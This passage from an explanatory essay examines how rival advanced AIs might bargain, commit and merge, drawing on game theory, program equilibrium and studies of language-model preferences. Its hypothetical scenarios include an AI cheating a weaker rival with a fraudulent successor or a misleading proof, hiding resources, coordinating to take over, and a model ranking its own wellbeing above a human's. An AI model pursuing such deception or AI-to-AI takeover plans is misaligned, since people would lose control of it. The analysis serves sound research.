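A change in relative power is more dangerous. Suppose A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today but is improving itself and will have an 80 percent chance next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If it waits, A will be able to claim at least 70, leaving B with 30 or less. A would promise B a permanent share of 55, since a war today is worth only 30 to A. But next year nothing would stop A from demanding more. B may therefore attack now, even though it understands A perfectly and both would prefer the promised deal. Superhuman prediction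 could make this worse, because an AI that foresees its decline earlier has longer to act on it.

Once a merger was complete, no separate rival would remain to reopen the terms. Merging also avoids a problem with ordinary concessions, which can strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. AIs that merge would hand their resources to a joint successor rather than to each other. A surprise attack would still be possible during the negotiations and the handover.

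Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. Most disputes involve several issues, and the parties can usually add payments or draw lots. Their forecasting ability has almost no effect on whether they can do this. Mafia families reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war, and Dai's paperclip and staple AIs settled their dispute with a coin toss.

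### Nash's rule and the value of a threat

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one deal from the many that beat having none. The parties start from the disagreement point, which is what each expects to get without a deal, and choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. In the example with 50 from war for A and 30 for B, a share of *x* for A has the product

(*x* − 50) × (70 − *x*)

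This is 75 at a share of 65 and reaches its maximum of 100 at a share of 60. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions alike, gives the same answer whatever units each party's utility is measured in, and doesn't change its answer when an option it wouldn't have chosen is removed.

The condition about units is useful for AIs because their utilities have no common scale. If the Astronomer multiplies all its utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the same outcome wins. The rule also works when the prize is more complicated than a single number. In the example with wire and sheet metal, a war was worth 72 clips to the paperclip AI and 48 tacks to the thumbtack AI. Nash's rule selects 100 clips and 100 tacks. The AIs can therefore bargain over the outcome and work out the weights afterwards.

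But other rules also look fair. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The paperclip AI could get at most 126 clips without leaving the thumbtack AI worse off than in a war, a gain of 54. The thumbtack AI could get at most 114 tacks on the same condition, a gain of 66. Giving each AI about 62 percent of its largest gain yields about 105.5 clips and 89 tacks. The paperclip AI does better under this rule than under the first, and the thumbtack AI does worse, so they have reason to disagree about which rule is fair.

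Both rules start from the disagreement point, so an AI can get a better deal by making disagreement worse for its rival. In the example with the prize of 100, say each AI can spend 5 on a weapon that adds 20 to the other side's losses in a war but doesn't affect who would win. If only A builds it, war is worth 50 to A and 10 to B, and A gets 70 under Nash's rule. The table shows what A and B have left after subtracting any spending on weapons.

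| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 60, 40 | 50, 45 |
| A arms | 65, 30 | 55, 35 |

Each AI does better by arming, whether or not the other does. When both arm, they get the same shares as before, and each has wasted 5.

In the LessWrong exchange, one participant raised the danger of such an arms race. Another replied that nobody would need to build the weapons, because the AIs could account for a possible arms race when they bargained. If both accept that arming would leave the shares at 60 and 40, they can agree on 60 and 40 without arming. This works well when they can tell what weapons each would have built and what those weapons would have done. But an AI can exaggerate an imaginary weapon even more easily than a real one, and building the weapon is a good way to settle a dispute about what it could do.

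### Is bargaining or enforcement harder?

The LessWrong writer cousin_it divides every conflict into bargaining, which picks one of the Pareto optimal outcomes, and enforcement, which makes sure nobody cheats. He thinks that enforcement is easy enough for AIs but bargaining is hard, and that the hardest part is defining the difference between bargaining and extortion.

If A refuses a share of 45 because it expects 50 from war, it is bargaining, since it would fight even with no hope of changing B's mind. The weapon in the table is closer to extortion, because A builds it only so that B will give up more to avoid it. B could adopt a policy of ignoring such weapons when it calculates a fair share, and if A knew this, it would have no reason to build them. However, many real weapons can both win a war and frighten an opponent. The AIs would therefore also have to bargain over how much of each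 other's strength counted.

Dai thought that enforcement was usually a larger obstacle to cooperation than bargaining. He asked cousin_it for cases where bargaining was the main thing stopping people from cooperating. Cousin_it named two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war, then suggested that AIs might avoid war by establishing who would win and making sure each knew that the other knew it too.

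Dai replied that this wouldn't be enough. Suppose everyone knows that A has a 90 percent chance of conquering B. B could surrender in exchange for compensation for its 10 percent chance of surviving the war. But once A had taken over, it could take the compensation back. Dai expected AIs to bargain better than humans, perhaps because they could examine their own utility functions and feed them into a formal rule. He thought easier enforcement alone would probably be enough to make coordination much less difficult.

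The two views conflict less than they seem to. Cousin_it calls bargaining the hard part on the assumption that AIs have solved enforcement, while Dai's evidence comes from companies and universities, where people haven't solved it. How well AIs bargain matters little until they can enforce the resulting deals, and then bargaining is the remaining problem. But the ability to enforce deals can also make bargaining harder, because an AI could use the same ability to bind itself to a demand.

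### Racing to commit

In a game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still swerve. *The Commitment Races problem*, a LessWrong post by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that advanced AIs could constantly be tempted to commit first in this way. An AI that chooses actions only by their consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a threat that it can no longer prevent. It therefore has reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

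Suppose that A and B will settle on 60 and 40 if both stay flexible. A could bind itself to demanding 65, which would leave B with 35, still better than the 30 it expects from war. B could bind itself to demanding 45, which would leave A with 55. An AI that commits gains 5 if the other stays flexible, but loses 5 if the other has also committed, because it ends up fighting when it could have given way. Each should therefore commit if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to have done so. If each puts the chance at 40 percent, both commit, and they go to war because their demands exceed the total by 10.

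Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a similar example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could try to avoid this conflict by promising to drop its demand if the other AI's demand turns out to be incompatible, but DiGiovanni argues that the other AI would then have a good reason to make a high demand and wait.

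Bargaining can fail even if neither AI is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs decide early on to punish bullies. One thinks that asking for more than Nash's rule allows is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. When they meet years later, their earlier decisions commit them to war. In the example of the clips and tacks, the paperclip AI would insist on 105.5 clips and the thumbtack AI on 100 tacks. They would fight because their materials can't yield both.

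An obvious objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't make such a stupid commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure is to commit early, before the AI has thought enough to see the danger. He answered another objection, that humans rarely ruin themselves this way, by saying that humans find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and wasn't certain the problem was a big one. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

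Even AIs that can read each other's code may fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, neither employer gets anything. Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a slot. Suppose each assistant expects the other's program to demand its own employer's favourite slot but give way to any program that never gives way. Each assistant's best response is then to submit a program that never gives way, so the two programs pick different slots and the meeting doesn't happen.

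Each assistant chose rationally given what it expected, and neither hid anything once the programs were submitted. The trouble arose because each relied on expectations about a program it had not yet seen. Capable AIs that had already made their commitments could therefore fight even if they were completely transparent when they tried to agree.

### Making failed negotiations less costly

If nobody can guarantee that negotiations will succeed, the parties could agree to make failure less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes, called safe Pareto improvements, that leave every party at least as well off no matter how the parties would otherwise have played. The parties can accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

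In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to claim it. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, each country gets −3 from the war. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries can't predict what the commissions will decide. They publicly instruct both commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat competing claims as if each country would still get −3.

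The commissions now face a choice with the same numbers as before, so they should decide as before. But when their claims clash, there is no war, and each country really gets 1 instead of losing 3. If each commission makes a claim a quarter of the time, the claims clash once in 16 cases, and each country gains an average of 0.25 from the change. If the claims always clash, each gains 4. The countries don't need to know how often the claims will clash, because the change never hurts them.

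This argument assumes that neither commission picks an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other commission does, and that both play two games with the same structure in the same way. For AIs, the second assumption is more fragile, because a negotiator that knows a clash is harmless must still act as if it were terrible, or it will start making bigger claims.

DiGiovanni's research agenda applies the idea to AIs that commit to honouring a simulated war if their negotiations fail. In the earlier example, a simulation that settles who wins but destroys nothing would give A 60 and B 40 on average. A would then have no reason to stay flexible, since it does better by committing to 65 and ending up in the simulation than by accepting 55. B would reason the same way. This does no harm if both honour the simulation. But if A has locked in its higher demand and then meets a rival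 that won't honour the simulation, the two fight a real war. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which an AI would make the same demands as it would without the simulation to fall back on.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organization that published the agenda, also considers two agents negotiating over the values of a successor, which is very close to a merger. One demands 50 percent and the other 80, which adds up to more than 100 percent. If the negotiation failed, the second agent would by default set off a doomsday device. With a safe Pareto improvement, both agents would still try to take over, but without the device, which removes the worst outcome.

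The parties may also disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for AIs that can read each other's code, in which each program includes a fallback it will accept if the original choices clash. Under certain assumptions about what the AIs believe, they are willing to use fallbacks that give each of them at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto optimal outcome. For the assistants, that means meeting in slot 3, where each employer gets 1 instead of nothing, though the total is still only half that of slot 1 or slot 2. The researchers also proved that the guarantee can't be higher without further assumptions. It already requires each AI to believe that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

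*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) widens the range of possible improvements. The players first play a symbolic version of their game, and its result determines what they do in the real one. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. The drivers can commit to real actions and payments that move every possible result halfway towards a payoff of 5 for each player. Each driver then loses only 2 in a crash, and the structure of the game stays the same.

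To see how often such methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Symbolic games with payments produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods. But they also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could use the payments to shift gains between them. Random games are a weak guide to how often rival AIs would be in a game where these methods work.

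Another of their methods brings in an outsider. The players agree that if their symbolic game ends in a crash, they will avoid the real crash but give the outsider everything the crash would have destroyed. The outsider pays for this right in advance, and the players keep the money whatever happens. The players therefore face the same incentives as before, but nothing is destroyed. But if two AIs control nearly everything between them, there may be no outsider left to buy the right.

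### What the contest before a merger costs

A merger avoids the losses of a war, but the rivals may first use up a lot of resources trying to improve their shares. In the table above, arming uses up 10, and it raises what a war would destroy from 20 to 60. If the negotiations then have a 25 percent chance of collapsing into war, the expected loss is 10 + 0.25 × 60 = 25, which is more than the 20 the AIs would have lost by fighting at the start. If they negotiate before arming, the same chance of collapse gives an expected loss of 5.

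So a merger in this example can prevent three-quarters of the losses from war or leave the AIs worse off than war would. The figures are invented, but any rule that bases shares on strength rewards an AI for getting stronger before the deal. The prospect of a merger may even intensify the contest, since the shares will be permanent.

Merging compares more favourably if the alternative is a long armed peace, because a completed merger ends the spending on deterrence. In his lecture *Causes of War* (2005), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev lists the costs of peace as a separate reason why rational parties might fight. If A and B each had to spend 2 a year on deterring the other, they would use up as much in five years as the war would destroy.

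The AIs would save the most by fixing their shares early, based on their current strength. An AI that is growing quickly would prefer to wait, but might accept early terms if its rival could otherwise attack while the rival still had a good chance of winning. By agreeing early, the AIs would risk settling on a principle before understanding where it leads, as Kokotajlo described. They could reduce that risk by first agreeing on a procedure for setting the shares and limiting their weapons while it runs, but each would then need to know what the other was building.

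## Could each side check that the merger is honest?

Dai's 2019 example of a war also shows why deals have to bind. A has a 90 percent chance of conquering B, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Instead of fighting, they could roll a ten-sided die, with B surrendering unless it lands on ten. The die gives them the same odds as the war and saves each side $1 trillion.

But if nothing enforces the result, A can lose the roll and attack anyway. War would cost A $1 trillion for a 90 percent chance of conquering B, so A will want to attack if conquering B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it. B would then have a 90 percent chance of losing its independence on the roll and, if it won the roll, a 90 percent chance of losing it in the war that followed, for a total of 99 percent. B does better to fight at the start, when the risk is only 90 percent. Both sides then pay for a war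 even though they agree on the odds, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

A completed merger leaves no rival that could attack later, but the handover is dangerous. Before giving up everything it owns, each AI needs to know that the successor will pursue the agreed goal and that the other side is giving up everything too.

### Building the successor under joint watch

An AI can't prove what it wants by sending its rival a copy of its code, because it could send one program and run another. A commenter on the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* raised this doubt about agents that meet as strangers, but thought that an agent would always know the goal of another agent it had created.

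On the SL4 mailing list, Tim Freeman proposed a procedure that uses this difference. To show B what code it runs, A builds a replacement for itself from scratch while B watches the whole process and sees which code goes into the new machine. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down, leaving B with a rival whose code it knows.

Dai's extension in 2009 was to have B hand over its resources and shut down as well. The full procedure, which he named secure joint construction, has four steps:

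1. A proposes a decision procedure for the successor, B makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
2. They build a new machine together, and each checks that it really runs the agreed procedure.
3. Each AI transfers all its resources to the new machine.
4. Both original AIs shut down.

Neither AI has to show the other its code, at least in this simple version, which is an advantage for rivals. Trading firms, for example, keep their algorithms secret because one firm's gain is mostly another's loss.

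The third step seems to put whichever AI transfers its resources first at risk, since the other might not follow. Dai's answer was to write a fallback clause into the successor. If only one AI transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted. It carries out the compromise only if both have transferred theirs.

Suppose the Astronomer and the Forester agree on a successor that will produce 10 telescopes and 10 square miles of forest. The Astronomer transfers everything it has to the successor first, and the Forester holds back, hoping to attack a rival that has just disarmed. But the successor fights just as the Astronomer would have, so the Forester can still expect only 3.6 square miles of forest from a war. It therefore completes the transfer, which gets it 10.

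The clause would show the Forester how the Astronomer makes decisions, including its plans for war, a drawback that Dai didn't discuss. The Forester has to inspect the successor, and a successor that can act exactly as the Astronomer would must contain all of this information. The Astronomer could put in a simpler fallback that reveals less, but it would then lose something by going first.

The successor must also be able to tell whether a transfer is complete. An AI could break the deal by handing over 90 percent of its resources and hiding the rest, and the clause may not detect this. One participant in the 2009 discussion pointed out that each AI would also have to trust everyone with some allegiance to the other, because they could carry on the other AI's work after it shut down.

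Another suggestion was to transfer the resources gradually and in plain view. A participant replied that any rule protecting the parties from losing even a small fraction would also make a single large transfer safe, and that some possessions can't be divided. An AI might hold legal privileges, for instance, or have obligations to third parties.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) compares gradual arrangements of this kind to nuclear disarmament. The players take turns giving up options, and each confirms the other's last step before taking its own. The schedule must never give either player a reason to stop halfway. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and working out whether it does is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists expect no fast method that works in every case. However, if the players can rule out acting at random, they can always reach cooperation.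 Conitzer and Oesterheld think this condition may suit AIs, which could commit to code that excludes certain random choices.

### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers have proved more about a related problem, in which two programs can read each other but don't merge. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to take 1 for themselves or give the other player 3. Each ends up with 3 if both give, but only 1 if both take. Yet taking leaves a player better off by 1 whatever the other does, so two selfish players both take.

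In another version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then makes the choice. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found a program that makes cooperation stable. It gives if the other program is identical to itself and takes otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pair a program equilibrium in 2004.

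*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. An extra space in one copy is enough to stop two copies from cooperating. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of mathematical logic, so their programs would not have cooperated with each other.

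A less strict program could simulate the other program and copy its choice. But if both players submit that program, the simulations never end. In 2019 Oesterheld found a simple fix, which is to have the program give immediately 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other to an average depth of about 100 levels, until one simulated copy gives immediately. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs give. A program that always takes would do worse, because it would receive 4 only 1 percent of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.03 instead of the 3 it would get by giving.

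One solution uses proofs. A program called FairBot gives if it can prove that the other program will give to it, and takes if it can't. No opponent can exploit FairBot if its rules of proof are sound. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do to each other, since each seems to need the other's decision before making its own.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both FairBots give. It applies to any formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots give. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and give, which makes P true. The formal system can establish this from the programs' code alone. It can therefore prove P, so both FairBots find the proof and give.

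The result depends on what the programs search for, so two programs that seem equally cautious to a casual reader can behave in opposite ways. If each program instead searches for a proof that the other will take, and gives only if it finds none, the same theorem guarantees that both will take.

FairBot also gives to a program that gives to everyone, even though taking would leave it with 4 instead of 3. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would refuse to give to a program that always takes. PrudentBot gives to FairBot and to itself, but takes from the program that gives to everyone. A companion paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), constructs a general framework for such agents, which can cooperate safely even if their code doesn't match.

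These are theorems about short, idealized programs. In 2019 Critch showed that a version of the FairBot argument still holds when the programs search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. Such programs can be run, but they may not be practical. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld said he really liked the work on proofs but wondered which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan suggested treating the proofs as a stand-in for good beliefs that agents have about each other, but neither was sure that the theorem would carry over.

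A merger is easier in this respect because A and B can design their successor to be easy to prove things about, while they have to work with each other's existing designs.

Tournaments between human-written programs are a small warning against superficial checking. In one from around 2014, many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

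### The same deals without merging

Dai conjectured in 2009 that AIs can enforce exactly the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's code. Cousin_it and Benja, another LessWrong participant, tested this by writing down a game for each method.

In the merging game, each AI submits a joint plan and a private fallback. If the plans match, a jointly built machine carries them out. Otherwise, each AI follows its fallback. The other game uses programs that read each other.

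Both games have the same stable outcomes. An outcome can be stable if it gives each AI, on average, at least its security level, which is the most the AI can guarantee itself whatever the other does. An AI that expected less would switch to the strategy that guarantees its security level. If an outcome gives both AIs at least that much, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to hold it down to its security level.

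In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 1, since a player can guarantee that much by taking. This allows some very lopsided deals. In Oesterheld's example, one player always gives and the other gives only 60 percent of the time. The first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.4. The first player still has no reason to back out, because the second player's program will always take if the first submits anything else. Enforcement therefore doesn't make the shares fair, and it would work just as well for an agreement that one AI had extorted from the other.

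The two games matched only after cousin_it and Benja had dealt with correlated play, in which both sides act on the same random result. The paperclip and staple AIs from Dai's earlier example need this because at most one of them can have 60 percent of the universe. If each tossed its own coin to decide whether to claim that share, both would claim it a quarter of the time, and neither would claim it another quarter of the time. If they share one coin, exactly one of them claims it every time.

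Programs that read each other can flip a coin or roll a die together without a trusted person to do it for them. Each AI picks a digit from 0 to 9, and the last digit of the sum is the result. If either AI picks at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks. A and B could use this as the ten-sided die in Dai's war. But they must pick at the same moment, as Dai pointed out, or use cryptography to get the same effect, because an AI that saw its rival's digit first could choose the winner.

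The first version of the merging game could not produce such a result. Once the AIs could write a lottery into the joint plan, merging could enforce everything open code could. Dai then added a step in which either AI could refuse to transfer its resources after the machine was ready. The outcomes stayed the same because the machine could carry out the fallbacks.

The result weakens one argument for expecting a single agent. If AIs can build a successor that both of them trust, they can also each rebuild themselves while the other watches, and stay separate. One participant in the 2009 discussion proposed that each AI construct a near copy of itself that kept its old goals and added only a protocol for making binding agreements. Dai preferred to think about a single machine mainly because it is simpler, since separate machines have to tell friends from enemies and reach agreement at a distance.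 He also regarded a group of machines running one decision procedure as a single distributed machine. But AIs that keep their own goals and sign binding treaties could still coexist as separate agents. They would need a reason to merge other than enforcement, such as avoiding endless bargaining or presenting a united front.

Proof can also help an aggressive negotiator. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* raises the possibility that open decision procedures would make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an AI that fears this can close the channel through which it would learn of such commitments. Its rival then has less reason to make them, though the rival might close its own channel too. Secure joint construction avoids part of the problem because neither side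 can present the successor's code as already finished, but an AI could still enter the negotiations irrevocably committed to its demands.

### Can a weaker AI check a stronger one?

The results about open code assume that both sides can understand what they read. Gatlen's 2025 response to AI 2027 questions whether this would be true of the scenario's two AIs, Agent-5 and the less capable DeepCent-2. He accepts that they might have good reasons to make a deal, because the weaker AI could still do terrible damage, for example by getting China to bomb American data centres. He put the chance that it had enough leverage for a deal at about 70 percent, assuming that negotiating had no downside, but he has doubts about whether the two AIs could carry the deal out.

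If Agent-5 is much more powerful, DeepCent-2 may not be able to tell whether the successor contains a trick. Gatlen compares this to the lemons problem in economics, named after the slang for a bad used car. A buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay the full price of a good one, so honest sellers may leave the market.

His own figures for a fight between the two AIs show how this could prevent a merger. Agent-5 has a 40 percent chance of winning, DeepCent-2 has a 10 percent chance, and there is a 50 percent chance that both perish. Suppose that Agent-5 offers DeepCent-2 a 20 percent share in the successor's goal, that both AIs value resources linearly, and that DeepCent-2 gets nothing if the successor is a fraud. DeepCent-2 expects 10 percent from fighting, so it should accept only if it thinks the successor is at least 50 percent likely to be honest. If it puts the chance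 at 25 percent, it needs a 40 percent share. Below about 17 percent, it needs more than 60 percent. That would leave Agent-5 with less than the 40 percent it expects from fighting, so an honest Agent-5 would rather fight.

A dishonest Agent-5 would agree to give DeepCent-2 any share, because it doesn't intend to keep the agreement. So an unusually generous offer should make DeepCent-2 more suspicious, and an honest Agent-5 can't earn its trust just by offering more.

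Gatlen also expects the two sets of values to be very hard to combine, because an AI's values are fused with the rest of its network. He gave a 90 percent probability that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99 percent accuracy. Agent-4 has a simpler version of this problem because it designs Agent-5 alone in the scenario, but he gave it only a 7 percent chance of aligning its successor well enough in the month the story allows. He makes clear that these are guesses and that his knowledge of verifiable contracts is limited. But if he is even roughly right about Agent-4, an AI can't always know the goal of an agent it has created, so watching the construction will not be enough to verify the merged AI's goal.

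The two AIs could avoid extracting anything by writing down the compromise and training a new network to follow it. DiGiovanni lists the contents of a jointly trained successor's "model spec", the document that describes how it should behave, among the things AIs might bargain over. Both parties could watch the training and check the data, code and machines, but they would still need to know what goals the training had produced.

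If neither AI can predict the result, they share the risk. The weaker AI is in more danger if its rival predicts better. For example, Agent-5 might propose an innocent-looking training recipe because it can predict that the resulting network will favour Agent-5, while DeepCent-2 can't.

### What proofs can cover

A weaker party can sometimes check work it could never have done. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why this is true of formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check each step. An AI may produce any amount of nonsense while looking for a proof, but a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so getting a false proof past it is close to impossible.

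Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to check. Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a version for the proof checker Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean checks the proof, so nobody needs to read those lines to trust the result.

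This is a good answer to part of Gatlen's objection. If Agent-5 could attach a formal proof that the successor will pursue the agreed compromise, DeepCent-2 could check it without being nearly as clever as Agent-5. But DeepCent-2 would have to understand exactly what the proof established. Fermat's theorem can be stated exactly in one line, but nobody knows how to write an equally exact statement that a neural network will pursue a given goal in every situation it meets. Agent-5 could therefore cheat by giving a valid proof of a slightly wrong statement.

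Formal verification of software has progressed rapidly for properties that people can state exactly. Verifying software used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

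EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries. They show that each program will exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume that the processor and operating system behave as they do in a mathematical model.

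Rival AIs could use such proofs for parts of a merger. They could prove that the software controlling the handover has no memory errors that a saboteur could exploit, and they could build the hardware together to check that it matches the model used in the proofs. But the proofs are about ordinary code. A program that runs a neural network can be free of memory errors while the network's goals remain hidden in the billions of numbers the program multiplies and adds.

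Inspectors can also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this reasoning doesn't always show what led the model to its answer. DiGiovanni mentions that AIs might make their commitments verifiable by developing interpretability tools, which look for meaning in a network's internal workings. His bargaining model doesn't assume that AIs will be able to check each other's source code.

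### A lottery instead of a successor

Gatlen suggested that two AIs unable to build a trustworthy successor might agree to delete one of themselves at random. In his example, the contract gives DeepCent-2 an 80 percent chance of being deleted and Agent-5 a 20 percent chance.

| | Fight | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent-2 takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

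Under the lottery, each AI doubles its chance of taking control. The single survivor is an existing AI that keeps its own goal, not a compromise agent, so nobody has to extract values from a network, write a compromise or inspect a new mind.

The AIs would still have to bargain over the odds. Gatlen's numbers keep the 4 to 1 ratio of their chances in a fight, but both AIs would do better than fighting under any lottery that gives Agent-5 a 40 to 90 percent chance. Nash's rule would divide the gain from not fighting equally, which would give Agent-5 only a 65 percent chance.

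Enforcement is the larger problem, as Gatlen recognized. Something has to ensure that the loser of the draw disappears, without giving either AI a chance to destroy the other beforehand, and no stronger third party exists to do it. If Agent-5 would fight after losing the draw and DeepCent-2 would not, DeepCent-2 has to win both the draw and the fight, as B did in Dai's example. Its chance of taking control is then 2 percent, compared with 10 percent without the contract.

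Secure joint construction could help here too. The AIs could build a device that takes charge of both sides' resources, makes the draw and releases everything to the winner. Its program could be short and its specification clear to both AIs, so it would be far easier to prove correct than a successor with a complicated goal. But the loser must be unable to fight back, so before the draw the device would need control of both sides' weapons, factories and computers, along with every hidden copy of either AI. DeepCent-2 would have to be sure that a much cleverer rival had handed over all of these.

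## What present AI systems show about combining goals

Nobody has tested whether two rival advanced AIs would merge, or whether their successor would do what they had agreed. But researchers have used language models from 2025 and 2026 to test several things a merger would need.

### Do the models have goals to combine?

A weighted sum needs two utility functions, and Ngo doubted that anyone could separate one from the rest of a neural network. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in the choices models make. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models these descriptions in pairs, and each model had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They then looked for the set of utilities that best predicted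 each model's choices.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of options produced a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a painting and the painting to the parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its prizes, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. When the largest models could answer in their own words, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

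Some of this order may arise because the models had to answer "A" or "B". In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model say that it was indifferent, and main findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when allowed to answer that two options were equal or that it depended, did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time. A model can be indifferent between some options and still have coherent preferences. An AI that doesn't care which of two things happens is easy to merge with, but it also has little reason to want a merger.

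Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. The researchers compared 100 of these seven-version sets with 30 alternatives each. On average, a model's preference for the outcome held steady or rose with each improvement in only 59.5 percent of cases.

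That figure sounds worse than it is, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps failed independently, a failure rate of about 8 percent per step would produce it. The general trend was strongly upwards, and the models ranked the seven versions almost perfectly when comparing them directly. Consistency didn't clearly improve with model size, though Mazeika and colleagues had claimed it did. In one family of three models, the middle-sized one did best, and all three improved when allowed to reason before answering.

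Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose, so their choices had consequences. They found fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. However, these models chose what to work on, whereas rival AIs would bargain over what the world should contain.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on their rankings of possible outcomes. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94 percent of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would pay for something the model had ranked either high or low.

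Judges who didn't know about the prizes preferred the work done for the higher-ranked prize 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77 percent of the time, so they had room to improve. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse when the prize was something harmful.

This result matters more for mergers than an occasional inconsistency does. An AI that ranks outcomes when asked, but won't work harder for the ones it ranks highly, has no reason to fight or bargain over them. The models in these studies are assistants trained to do what users ask. Dai expected stable, explicit values in AIs that repeatedly improve themselves, and none of these experiments tested such an AI.

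Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, probably because the models learn from overlapping data. This similarity doesn't necessarily remove the need for compromise, because two AIs with identical tastes can still be rivals if each wants to be in charge. In the same study, GPT-4o put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If another model valued itself in the same way, the two would look very similar but disagree about which of them to save.

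### Blending goals inside a network

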